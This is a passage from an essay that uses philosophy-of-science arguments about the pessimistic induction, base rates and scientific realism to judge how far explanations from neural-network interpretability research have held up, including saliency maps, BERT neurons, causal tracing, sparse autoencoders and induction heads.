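A third objection is that the failed theories are old. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that scientific output has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. He concluded that the theories cited for the pessimistic induction come from the period that produced the first 5% of all scientific work. Few of the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years have been abandoned. In a random sample of 40 theories, Moti Mizrahi found that scientists still accepted 72%, had abandoned 15%, and were debating the rest.

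These figures offer limited reassurance, because growth in the number of theories can produce them on its own. Suppose scientists overturn every theory exactly 80 years after accepting it, and the number of new theories doubles every 20 years. Only one sixteenth of all the theories ever accepted are then more than 80 years old. The other 94% are still accepted, although scientists will eventually overturn all of them. We therefore learn little from a high proportion of surviving theories unless we also know how long they have survived.

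Brad Wray made the related point that someone could have used Fahrbach's argument in 1890 to defend the theories of the previous sixty years, or in 1950 to defend those since 1890, and would have been wrong both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this treats science as equally far from the truth at every date, so that general relativity would be as likely to be rejected as the crystal spheres were, which is absurd given the evidence for general relativity. That is a fair answer for general relativity, but it relies on the evidence for that particular theory, and the overall growth of science adds little to it.

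Interpretability is growing much faster than science as a whole, so a larger share of its explanations are recent and have had little time to be refuted. If the number of published explanations doubled every year and each was refuted exactly three years after publication, seven eighths of them would be unrefuted at any given time. Most published circuits have not been refuted, but this is weak evidence for them, especially if nobody has tried to refute them.

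### Base rates

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that the pessimistic induction neglects the base rate of truth, the proportion of all candidate theories that are true. This objection would apply even if the sample of successful theories were fair.

Suppose that 5% of candidate theories are true, that true theories succeed 95% of the time, and that false ones succeed 10% of the time. Out of 2,000 candidates, we should expect:

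| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| False | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 285 | 1,715 | 2,000 |

Of the 285 successful theories, 95 are true, so a successful theory has a one in three chance of being true. Writing $T$ for "true" and $S$ for "successful",

$$P(T \mid S) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Success is strong evidence of truth among these theories. True theories succeed 9.5 times as often as false ones, so learning that a theory is successful raises the probability that it is true from 5% to 33%. Two thirds of the successful theories are still false, but only because most candidates were false to begin with. A historian who saw that proportion might wrongly conclude that success has nothing to do with truth.

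Laudan's estimate of six false theories for every true one doesn't undermine success as evidence. Success could still be just as good a sign of truth if one candidate in 58 were true.

However, the objection defends less of realism than it may seem to. In the example, someone who believes a theory because it is successful will be wrong two times out of three. Colin Howson had already made the corresponding objection to the no-miracles argument in 2000. Even if true theories nearly always succeed and false ones rarely do, it does not follow that a successful theory is probably true, because that also depends on the base rate of true theories, which the argument leaves out.

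Magnus and Callender conclude that both arguments fail. Doctors can learn how common a disease is because patients eventually develop symptoms, but true theories never show any further sign that they are true. If realists had an independent way to find out how many theories are true, they would not need the no-miracles argument. Otherwise, they have to assume that many are true, which their opponents deny. The pessimist has the same difficulty, since the induction requires truth to be as rare among present candidates as it was among past ones. Magnus and Callender recommend giving up such general arguments and examining the evidence for particular things, as physicists did to settle the dispute about atoms.

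*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019), one of several attempts to rescue the no-miracles argument, replies that the argument was only ever about well-established theories, not current theories in general. The base rate among well-established theories is presumably higher. If a successful theory from the example passed a second, independent test of the same quality, its probability would rise from 33% to 83%. The increase would be much smaller if the same false theories tended to pass both tests.

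Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann tried to estimate the base rate from the proportion of theories in a field that succeed. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, sets out and defends their argument. Let $k$ be the highest rate at which false theories succeed. Every successful theory is either true or one of these false successes, so $P(S) \leq P(T) + k$, and therefore

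$$P(T) \geq P(S) - k.$$

If many theories in a field succeed and false ones rarely do, many must be true. Florian Boge objected that the success of other theories in a field may be little evidence about a new one, just as we should not trust an unknown weather forecaster just because some others have done well. Nyström argues that this objection fails, but accepts that it can be hard to decide what counts as a theory or a success, and that a field may have too few cases.

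Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on Dawid and Hartmann's version to avoid the base-rate problem. For explanations of networks, its usefulness depends mainly on $k$. Suppose 60% of proposed explanations pass their tests. If false ones pass 10% of the time, at least 56% of all proposed explanations and 93% of those that pass must be true. If false ones pass half the time, as few as 20% of all proposed explanations and 33% of those that pass may be true. The pass rate would also be hard to establish, because researchers seldom publish explanations that failed early, and a search algorithm may discard thousands of candidate circuits before it returns one.

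Realists could present the argument as an inference to the best explanation instead of a calculation. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, concludes that this would make the pessimistic induction harder for them to answer. The argument would also then rely on explanatory virtues, so it could not help decide whether those virtues are evidence of truth.

Researchers who study networks can learn more about base rates than philosophers of science can. They can plant a mechanism, propose false explanations of it, and count how many pass a test, which gives an estimate of $k$ for that test and that kind of network. It is harder to measure what proportion of the explanations people propose are true, and the best evidence is how earlier explanations have fared under closer study.

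## The record of past explanations of neural networks

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that interpretability findings have routinely caused excitement but "none have stood the test of time". Its examples are saliency maps, feature visualisations, interpretations of single neurons in the language model BERT, a circuit in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and sparse autoencoders. It recommends putting fewer resources into the field.

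Something did go wrong in each of these cases, but usually only part of the original claim failed. The essay also leaves out some findings that have held up fairly well.

### Saliency maps and feature visualisations

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps look noisy. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, produces much cleaner maps by discarding negative values while working backwards through the network. People found such maps convincing because the highlighted areas were what a person would have pointed to, such as the outline of a bird.

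In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Plain gradient maps and maps from Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, changed a great deal in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using the network.

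AI Frontiers presents this as a result about saliency maps in general, although two of the methods passed. Even the verdict on Guided Backpropagation may be too harsh. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it even if the method is sensitive to the network. They made images that combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. The Guided Backpropagation map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the map for an untrained network highlighted both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the randomisation test, done properly, is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones, and they do not conclude that Guided Backpropagation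 is good.

Researchers still disagree about how to test these maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a 2026 case study on breast scans, cites an experiment in which several methods ranked pixels about as well as chance, but also later work showing that the way researchers alter the pixels can distort such results. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop diseases, repeated the randomisation test on Grad-CAM, and the maps again lost all connection with the leaf. So a plausible map is no longer good evidence of what a network uses, but Grad-CAM still passes the test it passed in 2018.

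Feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit detects. Researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, they infer that the unit detects feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a unit's visualisation doesn't reveal what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a six-unit circuit containing a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images. Its final unit responds to feathers in photographs and to donuts in synthetic images. Because the visualisation is itself a synthetic image, it shows a donut, although the unit doesn't respond to donuts in photographs. Doing the same to every unit in the final layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

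Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain a circuit like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified image classifier, Inception-V1. Each unit in its final layer stands for a known class. The researchers made a visualisation for each class and measured how similarly each earlier layer responded to it and to photographs of that class. On their scale, two photographs score 1 if they show the same class and 0 if they show different classes. The visualisations scored about 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, so those layers process a synthetic cat and a photographed cat very differently, even though both lead to the same answer.

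Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which images activate it most and least does not guarantee a good prediction of its response to any other image. The unit labels can still be correct, as they are for the final-layer units of Inception-V1, but the visualisations do not show how the network recognises the labelled classes in photographs. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

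Researchers are still trying to fix the pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that existing methods often produce unrecognisable images, and propose a method whose images are closer to natural ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the constraints researchers add by hand to make images look more natural may introduce biases.

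### A neuron for song titles

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to interpret individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For each neuron, they looked for a pattern in the ten sentences from a dataset that activated it most. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. A researcher who stopped there would have had a simple explanation that covered all ten sentences. But in passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date, and in novels, to characters taking things out of bags and pockets.

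This neuron was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether the sentences came from a neuron or were a random selection. Both found one for 20 of 25 neurons, 4 of 29 random sets of sentences, and 27 of 33 random directions in activation space. Random directions did about as well as neurons, which weakens the evidence that neurons have meanings. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

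Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, and so similar, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

We can use these figures to estimate $k$, the rate at which false explanations succeed. If we treat every reading of a random direction as false, $k$ is about 0.82 for this test. Readings of neurons passed the test at a rate of 0.80. Dawid and Hartmann's minimum for the proportion of true neuron readings is then 0.80 − 0.82, which is below zero. The success of the neuron readings is therefore no reason to think any of them are true.

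Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 27% of the word-neuron pairs they checked in novels and 23% in a set of Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of pairs, it moved steadily in the same direction in both, about twice the share expected if the two datasets were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

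*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one specific next word may avoid the problem, since their effect should be the same in any context. The sentences that most activated these neurons came from at least two collections of text, which is some evidence for this. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead researchers if it is most active in only one kind of text.

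### Where language models store facts

Interventions seem safer than looking at top examples, because they test what a component does. They can still mislead, as research on factual knowledge shows. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

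1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the saved activations. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, those activations carry information about the answer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs use the subject's name to retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence.

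They then tested the proposal by changing the weights of one middle MLP to store a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, 99.8% of these edits worked. This looks like strong confirmation, because they used the explanation to choose where to intervene and the intervention succeeded.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared, for each of 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, how strongly tracing linked the fact to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

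Part of the reason is that edits succeed so easily. The average edit scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Tracing also located many facts outside the layers where people usually edit, and the edits worked anyway. This weakens the original test, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success is weak evidence of where the model had stored the fact.

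Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing does not show which layer to edit. They still consider it a reasonable way to locate information, so they do not reject the claim that middle MLPs help recall facts. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. That would explain why an edit in the middle layers can succeed away from the fact's original location, but not why edits in the first layer succeed.

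Researchers have since found the average pattern in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar one in GPT-J, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original results in Gemma-2-2B. Individual facts are much harder to locate. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. The pattern also depends on the type of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the recall of facts is spread over more layers and positions in models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

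Confidence in the edits has fallen too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of reading and writing transformer weights directly, cites evidence that the edits succeed much less often in conditions closer to real use.

### Patching a direction that the model does not use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda offered an explanation of why editing and tracing disagree. They studied patches that replace an activation's component along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. When such a patch changed the output as expected, researchers had taken this to show that the direction carries a variable.

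A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Given an input $x$, the first unit equals $x$, the second is always 0, and the third equals $x$. The output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so it always equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second never varies. Only the third does any work.

A researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, using a value from a run with $x = 5$. The patch must raise the sum of these units from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly, although neither unit contributes to the network's normal computation. The first unit holds information that the network does not use. The patch carries this information into the second unit, which can affect the output but is normally dormant.

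Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in language models, in both the indirect object task and factual recall. They showed that such a direction is closely related to the weight changes that edit a fact, which would explain why edits work in layers where tracing finds little.

Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace activation patching. In the indirect object task, they used Wang and colleagues' circuit to decide where to look, and they also found a direction that passed further checks. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also cover some good explanations. Both sides could accept that a successful patch does not show whether the model normally uses the direction.

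### Sparse autoencoder features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million dictionary items on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They claimed that the items are interpretable and can be used to steer the model. One item responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To support their interpretations, they argued that the concept assigned to an item is reliably present when the item is active, and that turning the item up or down changes the output accordingly.

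These are better tests than a list of top examples from one dataset. But Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples because they were straightforward, and they acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the items capture the model's computations. The dictionaries explained as little as 65% of the variation in activations, and about 65% of the items in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

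In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Their main example worked well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified the feature, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

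Another item, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was active on "coffin", and when Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Steering confirmed that the item affects the output and helped show that its label was wrong. An item labelled as relating to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

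The labels also failed to distinguish similar items. Layer 18 has five items about coffee, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five items responded to each list. The intended item responded most strongly for only two of the five lists.

They chose these examples to illustrate problems and don't claim that they are typical, so the study gives no failure rate. Many of the faults may also be in the labels, which another language model wrote from samples of text. The model may still use a feature that detects "coff" even if the feature's label is bad. But people usually learn about a feature through its label, so they end up believing a claim about coffee.

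Other researchers have tested whether the dictionaries are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones on 113 datasets. They included conditions that ought to favour good features, such as few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

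In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. AI Frontiers reports that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This result is a good reason to work on something else, but it is weaker evidence that the features the autoencoders found are not real. An autoencoder that leaves out a third of the variation in a model's activations could describe many features correctly and still perform worse than a classifier that uses all of it.

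### Two findings that have mostly lasted

Researchers have scrutinized the indirect object circuit more than almost any other, and some of their findings have weakened the case for it. Other circuits can do the task in GPT-2, and Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores for published circuits, including this one, depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation.

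Other follow-up work improved the account. Wang and colleagues had found Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name, but had no good explanation of why a model would have them. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues studied one of these, head 10.7, on ordinary text. The head lowers a word's score when the word has already appeared in the text and earlier layers are predicting it again. This behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. The original description was therefore right but too narrow, because the head suppresses repeated words in general, not just names.

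In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Jack Merullo and colleagues tested whether the circuit for the indirect object task would help to explain another task, in which GPT-2 medium has to name the colour of one object from a list. About 78% of the important heads were the same in both tasks, but on the colour task the heads that should have suppressed the wrong answers did not. When the researchers intervened on four heads to make them behave as they do in the indirect object task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is strong evidence for the suppression step, because a false account of the original circuit would be unlikely to suggest such an effective repair in a different task.

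The step that detects repetition looks less well supported. If the model simply excluded whichever name occurred twice, it should do no better than chance when both names occur twice, but in Wang and colleagues' test it usually still gave the right name a higher probability. Jatin Nainani and colleagues reported in 2024 that the circuit also works on such sentences, but in a way the original algorithm does not describe.

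DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components of a circuit that helps Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions. AI Frontiers correctly reports that these components worked less well when the format changed slightly. But the researchers published this limitation themselves, so their claim was narrow from the start.

Induction heads are probably the most durable finding. Catherine Olsson and colleagues made two claims about them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the narrower being that many transformers contain heads that complete repeated patterns, even patterns of random tokens. Researchers have since found such heads in many models, and Trott's study shows that the previous-token heads that induction heads work with develop on a regular schedule.

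Olsson and colleagues also made the broader claim that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. In-context learning improved suddenly in training just as the heads formed, and changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement happened. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

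Later results narrowed this claim. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova found in 2024 that ablating a small share of the induction heads in two larger models lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. But Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that another type, function vector heads, matters more than induction heads when models learn a task from a few examples, especially in larger models. Function vector heads represent the task that the examples illustrate. Many of them began as induction heads earlier in training, which may explain why the timing fitted the original claim so well.

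### Does the record support the induction?

AI Frontiers argues mainly about the value of the research and gives no argument about whether its explanations are true. An argument of that kind, modeled on the pessimistic meta-induction, would need two premises: that most past explanations of neural networks that passed the tests of their day later proved false, and that present explanations resemble them in the relevant respects.

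The first premise depends on what counts as one explanation. Every case above contains something that failed or had to be narrowed, but dividing the cases into separate claims gives a different picture:

| Claim | Early evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation shows what a network uses | Plausible pictures | Mostly rejected |
| A visualisation shows what a unit responds to in photographs | Recognisable pictures | Narrowed |
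| A BERT neuron has one simple meaning | Top examples share a pattern | Mostly rejected |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | Edits at the suggested layers worked | Rejected |
| Middle MLPs help recall facts | Restoring their outputs restores the answer | Kept as an average pattern |
| A direction carries a variable if patching it works | The output changes as expected | Narrowed |
| Autoencoder items match their labels | Activation and steering fit the label | Narrowed |
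| The indirect object heads suppress one name and copy the other | Patching, and errors on repeated names | Kept in outline |
| Induction heads complete repeated patterns | They do so on random tokens | Kept |
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | Both appear at the same time | Narrowed |

Three of the ten explanations were rejected or mostly rejected, four were narrowed and three were kept. Someone else could classify the cases differently and get other numbers, but the table shows that some explanations have lasted. It also makes it plausible that researchers tend to overstate how general their findings are.

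The cases are also not a fair sample. They were chosen because they are famous, and famous claims attract critics, which makes failures look more common than they are. But nobody has retested most published circuits and features, so many failures may also have gone unnoticed. No one has counted all the claims, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

If a method turns out to be unreliable, every explanation that relied on it loses support, although some may still be true. A thousand papers that used Guided Backpropagation would therefore not be a thousand independent cases of a false explanation.

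A realist could object that several of the rejected claims were never successful in the relevant sense, because plausible pictures and shared patterns are not novel predictions. The no-miracles argument would then not apply to them. This objection is fair for saliency maps and BERT, but less convincing for fact editing, where the explanation led to an intervention that worked almost every time. Patching the wrong direction can succeed just as completely. Fact editing and patching are more useful as counterexamples like Laudan's than as part of an induction, because they show that an intervention can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation that motivated it.

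The second premise is true of some present explanations and not others. An autoencoder feature label that rests on top-activating examples and a few steering experiments closely resembles the labels that Ronge and colleagues found to be wrong. By contrast, an explanation that comes with a compact proof has passed a kind of test that none of the rejected claims faced. Asking how often claims have survived after passing a particular test therefore makes more sense than applying one failure rate to the whole field.

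In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts (2025) replies to people who dismiss the field. He similarly argues that it is wiser to "proceed claim by claim" than to dismiss entire areas. He notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. He also concedes that interpretability does not yet have a success story in AI safety. His examples are good evidence that the research has been useful, but weaker evidence that its explanations are true, since a partly false explanation can still suggest a good design.

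The record supports Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives better than it supports the induction. In several of these cases, the original researchers had not considered the explanation that later accounted for their results. Someone reading the top sentences for neuron 221 would naturally have compared "songs" with "questions about meaning", without considering the possibility that any direction in BERT would produce a pattern. Likewise, the obvious rivals to a patched direction are other directions that carry the variable, not a direction that works by activating a dormant unit.

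## Believing only part of an explanation

Many realists responded to the pessimistic meta-induction by believing only part of a successful theory. Such a theory can be right about some things and wrong about others, so perhaps people should believe only the kind of content that tends to survive revision. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect object circuit has survived in outline, although later researchers revised several details. Someone who had believed only the outline in 2022 would have had little to take back. But it is hard to know which part to believe before anyone has made the revisions.

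### Causes that researchers can manipulate

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters can have good reason to believe in unobservable things even if they distrust the theories about them. He described physicists looking for free quarks who changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He thought that people who use electrons as a tool for studying something else can't seriously doubt that electrons exist, even if every current theory of the electron is wrong.

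Nancy Cartwright defended a similar view in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). When her lemon tree fell ill, she guessed that water had collected at the bottom of the barrel it was planted in. She drilled a hole, and foul water ran out. Cartwright held that a causal explanation like this works only if the cause exists, whereas a fundamental law can organise many facts without being true. She therefore accepted inferences to causes, especially where experiments can check them, but not inferences to fundamental laws.

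Patching and ablation seem ideal for this kind of realism, because researchers can manipulate any component of a network as often as they like. A realist of this kind would believe that head 9.6 affects which name GPT-2 outputs, but would suspend judgement about the algorithm.

However, features are too easy to manipulate for success to show that they are real. Physicists can't spray a ball with particles that don't exist, but a researcher can add any direction to a network's activations, and a large enough addition will usually change the output somehow. A patch can even work through a direction that is dormant in normal use. Axel Gelfert raised a related objection to Hacking in 2003. Engineers control the "holes" in semiconductors, which behave like positively charged particles, but a hole is a place where an electron is missing. The engineers are manipulating something, but their success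 doesn't show that it is a particle.

Attention heads certainly exist, but the size of an ablation's effect is a poor guide to what they do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when later parts of a model compensate for a missing head. They define a head's direct effect (DE) as the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside what later components do with that output. If nothing later responded to the head, removing it would lower the logit by exactly this amount. They measure the discrepancy as

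$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from unrelated text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model's prediction improved when they ablated a head that had been helping. For some heads, they found no clear relation between the head's direct effect and the effect of ablating it.

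The term "self-repair" suggests spare parts that switch on when needed, but some of the effect is only arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no components after it, the change is

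$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The head looks only about 60% as important as its direct effect implies, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

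Another source of self-repair is neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. It would fall by the same amount if the head had added only 0.3 and no neuron had responded, so the size of the drop is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

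Self-repair also casts doubt on one of the roles in the indirect object circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that the Backup Name Mover heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing is missing. These heads also start copying names when given the Name Movers' normal input. Several heads may be able to copy the name, with the first to do so leaving a signal that it has been copied. If so, "backup" describes how these heads behaved in one experiment rather than a special role. This is speculative, and Rushing and Nanda mention evidence against it, including their impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads.

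If removing a component has a large effect under several reasonable kinds of replacement, we can still safely infer that it is causally relevant on the tested inputs. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches still work despite self-repair because a few components matter far more than the rest. Underestimating their effects somewhat doesn't remove them from the circuit, although underestimation can change whether borderline components are included. A small effect is therefore not good evidence that a component is irrelevant.

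Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to learn what a component does state its supposed operation before intervening, and work out which later quantities the intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they changed the name and position signals separately. Such an experiment tests a hypothesis about the component's role, which goes beyond believing that the component is a cause we can manipulate. Causal realism is fairly safe for networks, mainly because it leaves out most of what people want to know.

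### Structure that survives a change of parts

John Worrall proposed a different restriction in "Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?" (1989). Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, and on this basis he worked out how much light a surface reflects. For one polarisation, the ratio of the reflected wave's amplitude $R$ to the incoming wave's amplitude $I$ is

$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\tan(i - r)}{\tan(i + r)},$$

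where $i$ is the angle of the incoming ray and $r$ the angle of the refracted one. Light that strikes glass at 45° bends to about 28°, so the ratio is about 0.09 and the glass reflects less than 1% of the energy. Maxwell's electromagnetic theory gives the same equation, and physicists kept it when they gave up the ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about how its quantities are related. Structural realists believe in the relations, which would explain why Fresnel's predictions were so good.

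The counterpart for networks would be an algorithm that stays the same while the heads that implement it change, or a region of activation space that stays the same while its features change. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for such invariants, and think an explanation may hold at a higher level of description after it has failed at the level of components.

Curt Tigges and colleagues reported a well-known example in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it, the study tracked circuits, including one for the indirect object task, over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Which heads performed particular functions changed during training, but the overall algorithm remained stable. This supports a general claim about how such models do the task. It is a weaker parallel to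 Fresnel and Maxwell, though, because structural realism is about what survives when people change their explanation of the same thing, and a model halfway through training is a different network from the finished one. A list of heads that was correct for the halfway model can still be correct for that model even if the finished one uses different heads.

Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect object and colour tasks in a single network, but their results partly support the opposite conclusion, because the heads carried over to the second task better than their organisation did.

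The best evidence for structural realism comes from repeated explanations of one unchanged network. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and must produce D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They then ran an automated circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

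In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections found in either. Circuits from separate searches on the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search, and the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model processes rare and common words differently. The circuits also performed similarly. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another search of the same band, it performed 99% to 102% as well as on its own data. Transfer between bands was less even. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, while circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer ones, probably because the rare-word circuits were bigger.

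They also swapped whole activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a common algorithm than it sounds, because the swap worked best in the later layers, where the activation may already contain the finished answer.

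The main result is more convincing because a control showed that the method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or looking up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these models, circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

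However, in the copying task, the implementation of the abstract algorithm also stayed largely the same. Between 85% and 100% of the familiar copying mechanism, in which induction heads use information from previous-token heads, belonged to the set of connections common to all five conditions. Someone who believed in those particular heads would have done as well as someone who believed only in the algorithm.

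### Features that change and subspaces that stay

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for persistent structure in sparse autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 items. They counted an item as reappearing in another dictionary if some item there pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

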